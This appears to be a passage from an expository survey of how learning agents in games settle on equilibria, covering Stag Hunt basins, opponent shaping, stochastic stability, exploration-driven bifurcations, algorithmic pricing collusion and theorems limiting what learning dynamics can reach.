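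If an equilibrium satisfies a stronger condition, similar to the second-derivative test for a maximum, and such learners stay near it, their expected squared distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. If the equilibrium policies are deterministic, a modified projection step typically lets the learners reach them exactly in a finite number of updates.

None of these results gives the size of the full basin. Giannou and colleagues explain that no global guarantee is possible in general, because an unlucky series of random rewards can push learners out of a basin wherever they start, and the game may have other attractors, including ones that are not equilibria.

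As an example of the second problem, Bichler and colleagues give a game whose only strict Nash equilibrium does not attract every starting point. The game is Matching Pennies with a third action. If both players choose the new action, each earns a positive amount r. If only one does, that player earns −q and the other earns −q/2, where q is greater than 1. The strict equilibrium is for both to choose the new action. But if both players start out almost always showing heads or tails, the new action earns close to −q, which is worse than losing at Matching Pennies. Its probability therefore shrinks to zero, and the players keep cycling between heads and tails.

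### From pure starting profiles to sinks

*Swim till You Sink* proposes a faster calculation for learners that start at pure strategy profiles. It turns the preference graph into a Markov chain, which jumps from profile to profile with fixed probabilities. The probability of following an arrow is proportional to the gain of the player who switches. Each starting profile then has a probability of reaching each sink, called a hitting probability. This is the average of its successors' hitting probabilities for that sink, weighted by the chance of each jump, so the hitting probabilities satisfy a system of linear equations.

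In the two-learner Stag Hunt, at (stag, hare), the first hunter gains 3 by switching to hare, and the second gains 1 by switching to stag. From there, the chain therefore goes to all-hare with probability 3/4 and to all-stag with probability 1/4. If the chain is equally likely to start at each of the four pure profiles, it ends at all-stag with probability 37.5%.

This is more than twice the 16.1% found above, partly because the starting distribution is different and partly because the chain behaves differently from the noiseless replicator dynamic. Near (stag, hare), the replicator dynamic leads to stag only if 1 − x is smaller than about y³. If y is 0.1, x must be above 0.999, so almost all starts near this profile lead to hare. The 3-to-1 split depends on how the chain models noise.

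When a player earns the same from two actions (a tie), its strategy drifts randomly between them and takes much longer to get from one to the other, so the chain gives such moves a vanishingly small probability. Some groups of profiles can be left only through ties. The chain circulates inside such a group for so long that its exit depends only on how much time it spends at each profile, not on where it entered. The algorithm merges each of these groups into a single node and repeats until none remain. Its running time grows at most as the 4/3 power of the number of arrows.

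For mixed starting profiles, the same work uses simulation instead. In random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions each, it samples starting profiles, runs a noisy version of the replicator dynamic and averages the outcomes. Sampling stops when the running estimate is within 1% of the final one. This criterion shows that the estimate has stopped changing, but its accuracy can't be checked because the games have no known answer.

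### Learners that remember the last round

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* gives one of the few explicit basin calculations for learners with memory. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round, so each agent has four strategies and a pair has sixteen strategy profiles.

Two of the strategies form an equilibrium when both players use the same one. All-Defect always defects. Grim Trigger cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. The agents choose a random action a fixed share ε of the time, so two Grim Trigger players can return to cooperation after a mistake if both happen to cooperate in the same round.

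Both equilibria exist only for a certain range of discount factors γ. With very little exploration, the lower limit is

γ = (T − R)/(T − P)

where T is the payoff of a lone defector, R the payoff of mutual cooperation and P that of mutual defection. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 0.5. It rises to about 0.56 at ε = 0.1 and 0.64 at ε = 0.2. Below the limit, All-Defect is the only equilibrium and the learning settings cannot produce Grim Trigger. In some games there is also an upper limit, above which Grim Trigger disappears again.

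The agents learn in batches. During a batch both policies stay fixed, and each agent estimates how valuable each action would be if it played its best reply to the other's current policy. Between batches, it usually moves the values it acts on towards these estimates:

q ← (1 − α)q + αq*

where q* is the new estimate and α is the policy learning rate. With a small probability, called inertia, an agent skips this update. If α = 1, agents switch to their best reply immediately, and Grim Trigger has a basin of exactly 1/4. The bounds of 1/16 and 3/4 mentioned earlier are for Grim Trigger's basin, and they hold when both equilibria exist and the estimates are exact. The lower bound comes from the one profile of sixteen in which both agents start with Grim Trigger.

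A start in which one agent plays All-Defect and the other plays Grim Trigger shows what moves the basin within these bounds. The first agent's best reply is Grim Trigger, and the second agent's is All-Defect. If the first changes strategy before the second, both end up with Grim Trigger, and if the second changes first, both end up with All-Defect. Each agent changes when the difference between its values for defecting and cooperating after mutual cooperation crosses zero. If this difference starts at size d and moves towards a target of size g on the other side of zero, then for small α the crossing takes about

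(1/α) ln(1 + d/g)

batches. An agent with a larger target difference therefore tends to switch sooner. Let k be the first agent's target difference divided by the second's. If the initial differences are spread evenly, the probability of reaching Grim Trigger from this start is k/2 when k is at most 1, and 1 − 1/(2k) when k is larger.

Slower policy changes therefore favour whichever equilibrium has the larger target differences. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.5 and a lone cooperator's payoff of 0, Grim Trigger's basin lies between 34% and 69% in the limit as α, inertia and exploration approach zero and γ approaches 1. In one of the simulated settings, Grim Trigger's share rose by close to 150% from its baseline of 1/4. For other payoffs, a smaller α enlarges All-Defect's basin instead. The best replies and equilibria are the same for every α, so a graph of best replies could not show these differences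 in basin size.

The simulations used 2,000 runs for each combination of settings, and their results agreed with the bounds at the smallest α and inertia. They calculated the target values directly, as if each batch were infinitely long, so they did not test learners that estimate values from limited experience. The bounds also do not cover agents that remember the full outcome of the last round. With that memory, there are 256 profiles and a third symmetric equilibrium, win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent repeats its action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.

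### Pricing programs

A similar question arises in markets, where two sellers' programs may learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that independent Q-learning programs settled on this kind of collusion in simulated repeated pricing games. Klein found in 2021 that this can also happen when sellers take turns setting prices.

Researchers dispute how much these results apply to real markets. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites a 2026 paper by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who argue that collusion in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues takes implausibly long to develop. Even a large basin for collusion would matter little if sellers replaced their programs before they learned to collude. Den Boer and Meylahn have also argued that "algorithmic collusion" needs a proper definition before anyone can settle how common it is. The basin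 calculation for Grim Trigger suggests that a small α is another possible cause of collusion. An analysis of prices and costs would not reveal this, since a developer might choose a small α only to make learning more stable.

Real prices and quantities are often discrete, which makes certificates harder to find. Bichler and colleagues study two firms that each choose how much to supply to a market. When the quantity can be any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is for each firm to supply 2/3, and gradient learners converge to it from any start if their steps are small enough. When firms must choose multiples of 1/7, there are three pure equilibria, and in each one at least one firm is indifferent between two quantities. The squared distance to any one of these equilibria no longer provides a certificate. A certificate for the whole group might still exist, but Bichler and colleagues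 leave that as a research problem.

### How opponent shaping moves a separatrix

A learner can also change the basins by taking into account how its own behaviour affects what the other agents learn, which is known as opponent shaping. An early method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose the first player controls x and earns V₁, while the second controls y and earns V₂. An ordinary gradient learner treats y as fixed. A LOLA learner expects y to change by η ∂V₂/∂y, where η is the opponent's step size, and estimates its payoff after that change as

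V₁ + η (∂V₂/∂y)(∂V₁/∂y)

It then counts how x affects the opponent's step. This adds one term to its ordinary gradient:

∂V₁/∂x + η (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)(∂V₁/∂y)

The second derivative measures how a change in x alters the opponent's next step, and the last factor measures how much that step is worth to the first player.

In the Stag Hunt, the extra term is 16ηx. It is never negative, because a hunter who hunts stag more often makes stag more attractive to the partner, and benefits when the partner hunts stag. If both hunters use LOLA with η = 0.05 and keep their probabilities between 0 and 1, the separatrix moves from x + y = 1.5 to x + y = 1.25, and stag's basin grows from 12.5% to 28.1% of the square.

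The effect depends on the game. For the pair with payoffs xy and −xy, ordinary learning in discrete steps moves away from the equilibrium. The extra terms are −ηx and −ηy, which pull both learners towards the equilibrium and make it an attractor if the steps are small enough.

### The basin-entry experiments

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* tests a related method, Meta-MAPG, which looks ahead over several updates. It adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction for how that policy affects other agents' updates. At a Nash equilibrium where every agent's gradient is zero, the own-learning correction is also zero, but the peer-learning correction generally is not.

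On a 21 by 21 grid of starting policies in a Stag Hunt, the share that reached cooperation rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. The 27.0% is not comparable with the 16.1% above, because the learning rule is different. In a separate test, the experimenters ran each version 100 times from matching random seeds and counted how often it reached cooperation:

| Corrections used | Stag Hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
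|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning correction alone made no clear difference in either game, since the gap between 32% and 37% is within the margin of error. Making the ordinary updates as large as Meta-MAPG's early ones left cooperation in the Stag Hunt at about 27%, so larger steps do not explain the gain. Strengthening the correction raised the share of cooperative starts to 62.8%.

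The theory behind the method predicts a larger certified region only under a local alignment condition. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the correction at the target equilibrium. The condition is that every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is negative, which means that the correction changes in a way that strengthens the pull back towards the equilibrium in every direction. If μ is the strength of the ordinary pull, μ_M the extra pull from the correction, λ the weight on the correction and L a bound on how quickly the pull changes from place to place, the certified radius grows from μ/(2L) to

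(μ + λμ_M)/(2L)

Instead of measuring μ_M, the experiments compared the direction of the first peer-learning correction with the direction towards mutual cooperation. The average cosine between the two was 0.83 (1 means identical directions). Of the 441 cells in the grid, 72 switched from failure to success and none switched the other way. These results support the idea that the correction helps by pointing towards cooperation, but they do not establish the condition. The theorem also assumes an equilibrium at finite parameter values, whereas the policies in this test reach pure cooperation only as their parameters go to infinity.

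A permanent correction can also move the resting point away from the original equilibrium, by an amount proportional to λ when λ is small. The same study proposes switching the correction off once learning has entered the target basin. It claims that learning then converges with probability 1, but the theorem it relies on, from Giannou and colleagues, guarantees convergence only with probability 1 − δ. Switching the correction off made no clear difference in the Stag Hunt, where 42.5% of 80 runs reached cooperation, compared with 41.25% when it stayed on.

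The results for neural networks are much less clear. These experiments used a simplified version of the corrections and 25 seeds for each method. In a cooking game where two separated cooks must work together, peer-learning alone had the highest average return, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learning and 2.71 for both corrections. But the median was zero for every method, and one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of peer-learning's average. Ordinary learning succeeded in more runs. When the corrections were switched off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task. In three other cooperative tasks the methods performed about equally, and in a neural version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma every run ended in mutual defection.

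## How noise and training settings change the outcome

Persistent noise from exploration and random rewards can push learners from one basin of attraction into another, so a long run may visit several attractors. Training settings affect how often this happens, and some also determine which attractors exist.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose 20 hunters play the Stag Hunt, each against the other 19. In every round, each hunter may reconsider its choice, and those that do choose the action that would currently earn more. Stag earns more if at least 15 of the other 19 hunters choose it, since its average earnings are 4 × 15/19 = 3.16 with 15 and 4 × 14/19 = 2.95 with 14. All-stag and all-hare therefore both last forever if nobody makes a mistake.

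Suppose each hunter also switches by mistake with a small probability ε per round. Starting from all-hare, it takes 15 simultaneous mistakes to make stag the better choice for the five remaining hare hunters. If these five reconsider before the others, the whole population ends up hunting stag. Starting from all-stag, five simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice for the 15 remaining stag hunters, because each then has only 14 partners who hunt stag.

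The chance of leaving all-stag in a given round is therefore of order ε⁵, and the chance of leaving all-hare is of order ε¹⁵. In the long run, the ratio of time spent at all-stag to time at all-hare is of order ε¹⁰, which is 10⁻²⁰ when ε = 0.01.

Because mistakes can lead from any state to any other, the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it started. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero. Here only all-hare is stochastically stable. Foster and Young introduced this approach in 1990, and Young developed it further in 1993. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) showed that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, stochastic stability favours the risk-dominant one. Garrido-Merchán describes the same tendency in noisy independent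 learning.

With more than two stable states, the hardest one to leave is not always the stochastically stable one. Suppose it takes five mistakes to go from A to B or C, three to go between B and C, six to go from B to A, and seven to go from C to A. A is then the hardest to leave. A state's score is the lowest possible total of mistakes when one exit is chosen from each of the other states so that all routes lead to it. The score is 9 for A and 8 for both B and C, so B and C are stochastically stable. The population spends almost all its time in these two states, moving between them many times before it makes the six mistakes that take it from B to A.

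### When mistakes are not equally likely

In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) object that these predictions assume that the probabilities of mistakes shrink at the same rate in every state. If mistakes represent experiments, for example, agents that already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment.

In their example, two players who both choose action 1 earn 8 each, and two who both choose action 2 earn 6 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Action 1 is better only if more than 60% of the others choose it, so with equal mistake rates the population settles on action 2. But suppose the mistake rate is εᵃ in the basin of the better equilibrium and ε elsewhere. In a large population, the predicted outcome switches to action 1 once *a* exceeds about 1.5. For the 20 hunters, the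 prediction reverses once *a* exceeds 3, because five mistakes at rate εᵃ are then less likely than 15 at rate ε.

Halving the mistake rate ε at one equilibrium would not change which equilibrium is stochastically stable, because a constant factor doesn't change the powers of ε. Bergin and Lipman prove that a suitable choice of small mistake rates can bring the long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes. A forecast based on stochastic stability therefore needs a model of how the agents explore.

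Under Boltzmann exploration with temperature T, an agent that knows its payoffs makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by c with a probability of roughly exp(−c/T). The first hunter to leave all-stag loses 1, and the next four lose 0.79, 0.58, 0.37 and 0.16, for a total of about 2.9. The 15 mistakes that lead out of all-hare lose a total of about 22.9. The probabilities of the two escapes are of order exp(−2.9/T) and exp(−22.9/T), so Boltzmann exploration favours hare even more strongly than equal mistake rates do.

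### The cheapest way out

The mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell developed a general version of this calculation for systems with small continuous noise. Write the learning as

dx = F(x) dt + √s dW

where F is the average direction of learning, dW is a small random shock and s is the noise strength. A path that follows F needs no help from the noise. Any other path has a cost:

½ ∫ (dx/dt − F(x))² dt

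The quasi-potential of a state is the smallest action of any path to it from the attractor, where action measures how hard noise must push the system along the path. If V is the lowest quasi-potential on the separatrix, the typical time to escape grows like exp(V/s) as the noise level s becomes small. In the mistake model, V corresponds to the number of mistakes needed to escape and s to 1/ln(1/ε). For example, when escape takes five mistakes, the typical time grows like ε⁻⁵, which equals exp(5 ln(1/ε)).

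For a single learner that trains in self-play by following the slope of its own payoff, F(x) = 4x − 3, with x kept between 0 and 1. The path out of an attractor that needs the least noise retraces the learning path backwards at the same speed. The noise needed is twice the integral of |F| between the attractor and the separatrix at 0.75, which is 0.25 from stag and 2.25 from hare. The ratio is 9, compared with 3 for the mistake counts, because a learner leaving hare has three times as far to go and also faces a stronger pull back.

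If a training algorithm has step size η and the random error in each gradient estimate has variance v, then s is about ηv. Halving the step size therefore halves s and doubles the exponent in exp(V/s). For this learner's escape from stag, reducing s from 0.02 to 0.01 raises exp(V/s) from about 270,000 units of time to about 72 billion.

When the learning dynamics have a rotating part, as in many games, the most likely path out of an attractor under weak noise is generally not the learning path in reverse, and finding it requires a numerical search over paths.

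### Waiting longer than the training run

A common objection to stochastic stability is that it predicts long-run behavior, which training may never reach. With ε = 0.01, the chance that exactly five of the 20 hunters make a mistake in the same round is about one in 750,000. In a population of 40, leaving all-stag takes ten mistakes, and the chance of exactly ten in the same round is about one in 160 billion. A training run of 10,000 rounds that starts at all-stag will almost certainly end there, even though hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

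Ellison replied in 1993 that transitions can be fast if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters stand in a circle and each plays only against the two beside it. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour earns 2 on average, so it switches to hare when it reconsiders. If a hunter switches to hare by mistake and a neighbour reconsiders before that hunter does, the neighbour switches too, and neither then has a reason to switch back. Hare then spreads around the circle in both directions.

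With 20 hunters and ε = 0.01, a mistake occurs about once every five rounds. Even in a circle of 1,000 hunters, one mistake can be enough to move everyone from stag to hare, while a population in which everyone plays everyone would need 250 mistakes. Moving from hare to stag is still slow, because a hare hunter switches only if both neighbours hunt stag. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore never switch, and leaving all-hare on a circle of 20 takes at least ten mistakes.

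### How exploration removes an attractor

Exploration can also change the outcome without any lucky series of mistakes, because it moves the attractors themselves. In the simpler Boltzmann Q-learning equation, the one-learner Stag Hunt becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(4x − 3) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

At a rest point between 0 and 1, the bracket is zero, so

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (4x − 3)/T

At low temperatures, this equation has three solutions: an attractor near hare, the separatrix, and an attractor near stag. As T rises, the last two approach each other:

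| Temperature | Separatrix | Stag attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.782 | 0.99995 |
| 0.20 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| 0.27 | 0.894 | 0.953 |
| 0.278 | 0.917 | 0.933 |
| 0.28 | none | none |

They meet where the two sides of the equation have the same slope as well as the same value. The slopes are 1/(x(1 − x)) and 4/T, so T = 4x(1 − x). Substituting this into the rest-point equation gives

4x − 3 = 4x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

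The solution is x ≈ 0.925, which gives T ≈ 0.279. At this temperature, an attractor and an unstable rest point merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Above it, only the hare attractor remains.

Suppose the learner starts near stag at T = 0.1 and the temperature rises slowly. The probability of hunting stag declines gradually to about 0.92, then drops to about 0.00002 just above T = 0.279. Lowering the temperature back to 0.1 restores the stag attractor, but the learner stays at hare because its probability of hunting stag would have to be above 0.782 to reach that attractor. This dependence on a setting's past values as well as its current one is called hysteresis.

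Many training schedules start with a lot of exploration and gradually reduce it. In this game, such a schedule leads to hare from any starting policy if the temperature stays above 0.279 for long enough. The only rest point at those temperatures is below 1/2, however high the temperature, and the separatrix that appears on cooling is always above 0.75, so the policy starts cooling on the hare side.

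The jump disappears in games where neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If hare pays 2 instead of 3, the two attractors move continuously toward each other as T rises and merge at x = 1/2 when T reaches 1. When T falls again, small random differences determine in which direction the learner leaves 1/2.

### Two learners with different exploration rates

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) works out all the rest points for two players with two actions each. Any positive temperature makes volumes shrink, which rules out limit cycles in this two-dimensional system, so learning always converges to a rest point. For example, the loops of Matching Pennies become inward spirals. This result holds only for the simpler equation, and the ordinary algorithm can still cycle.

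In games with several Nash equilibria, only one rest point remains once exploration exceeds a critical level. In most coordination games, this change is discontinuous, and the remaining rest point is the one near the risk-dominant equilibrium.

One player's exploration can be enough to cause the jump. Suppose only the first of two hunters explores, while the second always plays its best reply. As long as the second hunts stag, the first also hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)). This probability drops below 0.75 when T exceeds 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. The second hunter then switches to hare, and the first soon follows.

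Unequal exploration can also create attractors that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose action 1 always gives the first player a higher payoff than action 2, by 1.1 if the second player also plays action 1 and by 0.1 otherwise. The second player does better with action 1 only if the first plays it more than 80% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play action 1. But if the second player hardly explores and the first has a temperature between about 0.07 and 0.79, learning can also settle where the second player almost always plays action 2. The first player's advantage from action 1 is then only 0.1, so it plays action 1 less than 80% of the time, which makes action 2 better for the second player. Kianercy and Galstyan show that such extra rest points disappear when both temperatures are low enough, and never occur when the two are equal.

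### What an exploration cycle can gain or lose

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* extends part of this analysis to potential games of any size. It proves that learners with constant exploration rates always converge to the set of rest points of the Boltzmann equation, even if their rates differ. Learning increases the sum of the game's potential and each player's entropy weighted by its exploration rate. This sum can have many local maxima when exploration is low, but has only one, close to uniform random play, when exploration is high.

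A temporary increase in exploration can therefore move learners to a different equilibrium. The paper proves that, for any number M, there are games in which such an increase multiplies every player's final payoff by M, and others in which it divides every player's final payoff by M. As an example of a large loss, suppose that two stag hunters earn 100 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. If one hunter chooses hare and the other chooses stag, the hare hunter earns 99.5 and the stag hunter earns 0. Hare is risk-dominant because a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone loses only 0.5, while one who leaves the hare equilibrium alone loses 1. One cycle of high exploration can thus reduce both payoffs from 100 to 1.

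The same mechanism can move learners out of a poor equilibrium. In one simulation of a two-player potential game with ten actions per player, learners started from a grid of 100 points and settled at various local optima. After exploration rose and fell again, all of them reached the best one.

In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria, the timing of exploration affects which equilibrium they reach. In two of the paper's simulations, the first player's exploration rises and falls in the same way. The second player follows a similar cycle in one simulation, while in the other its exploration starts high and steadily decreases. The two simulations end at different equilibria, although exploration ends at zero in both. A forecast for this game would need both players' full exploration schedules.

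### Slow recovery as a warning

A saddle-node bifurcation often gives a warning, because the pull back to an attractor weakens as the attractor approaches the separatrix. According to the stability formula of Kianercy and Galstyan, a small disturbance to the one-learner Stag Hunt near stag shrinks at a rate of

α(1 − 4x(1 − x)/T)

per update, where α is the learning rate. At the bifurcation, T equals 4x(1 − x), so the rate is zero. With α = 0.01, a disturbance takes about 100 updates to shrink to 37% of its original size at T = 0.1. It takes 118 updates at T = 0.2, about 300 at T = 0.27, and about 1,050 at T = 0.278.

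Because of this slowdown, each random shock to the learner takes longer to fade, so the policy's variance grows and its values at successive updates become more similar. A designer can measure these changes during training without knowing the payoffs. The designer can also measure recovery directly by perturbing a copy of the learners and timing their return.

The warning is useful only if the setting changes slowly compared with the recovery time. If T goes straight from 0.1 to 0.3, the stag attractor disappears with no slowdown beforehand. An escape caused by noise at a constant temperature also comes without a slowdown, because the attractor hasn't changed. In the 20-hunter population, five hunters may happen to make a mistake in the same round, and the rounds before it look like any others.

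Even a gradual approach to a saddle-node bifurcation may give little warning. When the two hunters have equal temperatures at 95% of the critical value, they recover at 41% of their normal speed. But if the second hunter's temperature stays at 0.01, the first hunter's critical temperature is about 0.84, and at 0.80, also about 95% of that value, the pair still recovers at 92% of normal speed. The second hunter barely changes its choice until the first is very close to the point where hare becomes the better reply.

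Slow recovery can also occur when no jump is coming. In the version where the payoff for hare is 2, recovery also slows to a halt at T = 1, but the rest point there changes gradually.

### Small samples and small populations

Noise also comes from learning with limited data. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites a 2023 study by Barfuss and Meylahn of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember the last round. Random variation in finite batches of experience made cooperative outcomes about twice as common as in the deterministic limit. So noise can favour the outcome with higher payoffs in one game and the safer outcome in another.

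Agents in a population may also meet partners at random. *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* (Merrill and McAvoy, 2025) studies learners that play repeated games in pairs. Each agent's strategy gives its probability of cooperating after every possible outcome of the previous round. After each game, the agent adjusts its strategy in the direction that most increases its expected reward against its current partner. Some populations kept the same pairs throughout, while others formed new random pairs after every update.

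In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 50 agents, fixed pairs quickly learned to defect. With random partners, the average reward also fell at first but recovered as the population learned to cooperate. Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate even after the partner has defected. Meeting such partners gives an exploitative agent a reason to cooperate more. In a fixed pair that has settled on mutual defection, neither agent meets anyone who could change what it learns.

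They then varied the population from 2 to 50 agents, with 25 runs at each size. Small populations mostly ended in defection, but those of about ten or more consistently reached cooperation. The time to converge hardly changed with size.

Chance escapes like those of the 20 hunters become exponentially rarer as the population grows, so if cooperation arose from them, we would expect the opposite result. A larger population starts with a wider variety of strategies and gives each agent more partners, and Merrill and McAvoy attribute the cooperation to this variety. But their experiment changed population size, starting variety and the number of partners together. Starting every population with the same mix of strategies would help separate these effects.

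More variety in starting strategies did not always help. Of the five starting distributions compared, the one with the most extreme strategies gave the lowest final rewards. Many of its agents began close to always cooperating or always defecting, where the slope of the reward is near zero, so they learned little. With neural-network agents, however, fairly extreme starting strategies reliably led to cooperation, while uniformly distributed ones often did not.

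Earlier studies found that random partners lead to widespread defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the difference may arise because those studies used Q-learning, single-round games or too little training. If so, whether random partners help or hurt cooperation depends on the learning rule and the game.

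## What no method can predict

Every forecasting method described so far works only for some games or some learning rules. Several theorems show that no method could work for all of them, but each theorem rules out less than it first appears to.

### Learning without using the others' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player updates its strategy without using the other players' payoffs. The replicator dynamic and Q-learning are uncoupled, but LOLA isn't, because each learner uses the slope of its opponent's payoff.

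*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no uncoupled dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules whose direction of change depends only on the current strategies. It also requires that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially fast.

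Variants of Matching Pennies show why such rules fail. Suppose the first player earns *a* if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. If the second player shows heads with probability *y*, the first player earns an average of *ay* from heads and 1 − *y* from tails. These are equal at *y* = 1/(1 + *a*), so the first player's payoffs determine the second player's equilibrium strategy. Likewise, the second player's payoffs determine the first player's equilibrium probability *x*.

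If we vary the second player's payoffs and keep the first player's fixed, the equilibrium moves to a different x, but y stays at 1/(1 + a). An uncoupled first player follows the same rule in all these games, and dx/dt must be zero at the equilibrium of each. This makes dx/dt zero all along the line y = 1/(1 + a), so a small change in x alone doesn't affect it. By the same argument, a small change in y alone doesn't affect dy/dt. Both diagonal entries of the matrix of partial derivatives are then zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore can't both have negative real parts, which is required for disturbances to die out exponentially.

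*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled players can get around the theorem if they experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. Such players can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if no player changed its action between those two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Two stag hunters who follow this rule settle after ten rounds on average, and are equally likely to settle on stag or hare. Because the players search at random, the search takes much longer as the game grows. Ten players with two actions each and a single pure equilibrium may need about a million rounds.

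Uncoupled rules that use only the latest round can't reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, among large random games that have a pure equilibrium and many players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule of this kind reaches one in all but an exponentially small fraction.

### A loop of equilibria

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, a preprint of a theorem published in 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. They use a game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986, in which the first number is the row player's payoff:

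| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The Nash equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments through (top, left), (top, right), (middle, right), (middle, centre), (bottom, centre) and (bottom, left). On each segment, one player mixes between two actions that give them the same payoff.

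The theorem concerns continuous, deterministic dynamics without memory. In this game, no such dynamic has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent set, the states to which learning can return with the help of tiny jumps. If one did, the loop would be an attractor that draws in the entire strategy space. A rubber band lying along the loop can shrink to a point within the strategy space, because the space has no holes. If learning moves every stage of this shrinking towards the loop, then after enough time all the stages lie inside a thin ring around the loop, so the band can shrink to a point without leaving the ring. That is impossible, because the band goes round the hole in the ring. The formal proof uses the Conley index, an algebraic description of such holes.

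Learning can still reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting state in every game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) gives a trivial rule that does this, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. If we adjust the rule so that learners also stop at the other equilibria on the loop, tiny jumps can carry the state along the loop, away from the chosen equilibrium, until one more jump takes it off the loop and it travels back to the chosen equilibrium through states that are not equilibria. Those states are therefore also chain recurrent. The theorem excludes only a stronger kind of convergence, in which the loop attracts as a whole.

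The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games have an odd number of isolated equilibria, and in these games the chain recurrent set of a version of the straight-line rule is exactly the set of equilibria.

A second theorem covers approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these equilibria still form a ring with a hole for ε up to about 0.09. Small changes to the 18 payoffs don't close the hole, so the result holds for a set of games with positive measure. The theorem rules out a dynamic whose chain recurrent set is the whole ring, but learning in these games may still converge to a single exact equilibrium inside the ring.

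### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The straight-line rule requires finding an equilibrium first. This problem is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class PPAD. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ PPAD). Finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is equally hard.

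This also limits learning. If a learning rule with updates that are fast to compute always came close to an equilibrium within a polynomial number of steps, simulating it would be a fast way to find approximate equilibria. Unless P = PPAD, every rule with fast updates must therefore either miss the equilibria of some games or need more than a polynomial number of steps to get close to them.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule that converges to equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD even if it needed exponentially many steps, as long as each step was fast to compute. They prove this for the straight-line rule. A single step of that rule gives the direction of the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy because, with two players, the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in one variable. Computing one step is therefore as hard as finding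 the equilibrium.

For other rules, they have a partial result. If both the rule and a Lyapunov function that tracks its progress were fast to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, an equality most researchers also doubt. They also show that the usual kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its next step at chosen points, cannot establish the full conjecture unless P = PPAD.

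### Games that imitate other systems

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, prove that no short list of simple patterns covers the behavior of learners that miss the Nash equilibria. For any smooth system of differential equations on a region with the shape of a strategy space, any error ε and any length of time T, there is a payoff matrix for which a replicator learner in self-play stays within ε of that system until time T, after a smooth change of coordinates.

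The proof approximates the system with polynomials and turns each product of variables that appears in them into an action. A simple example is dx/dt = x(1 − x²), which draws every positive x to 1. The quantity m = x² follows dm/dt = 2m(1 − m). Now turn m into a probability, p = m/(1 + m). After a change of speed, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is the replicator dynamic for a learner that earns 2 if its copy picks the other action and 0 if both pick the same one. The attractor at x = 1 has become p = 1/2.

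Andrade and colleagues apply the method to the Lorenz system, three equations with a butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor. This produces a game with 11 actions in which the learner's strategy follows that attractor exactly, even though the learner's average regret goes to zero.

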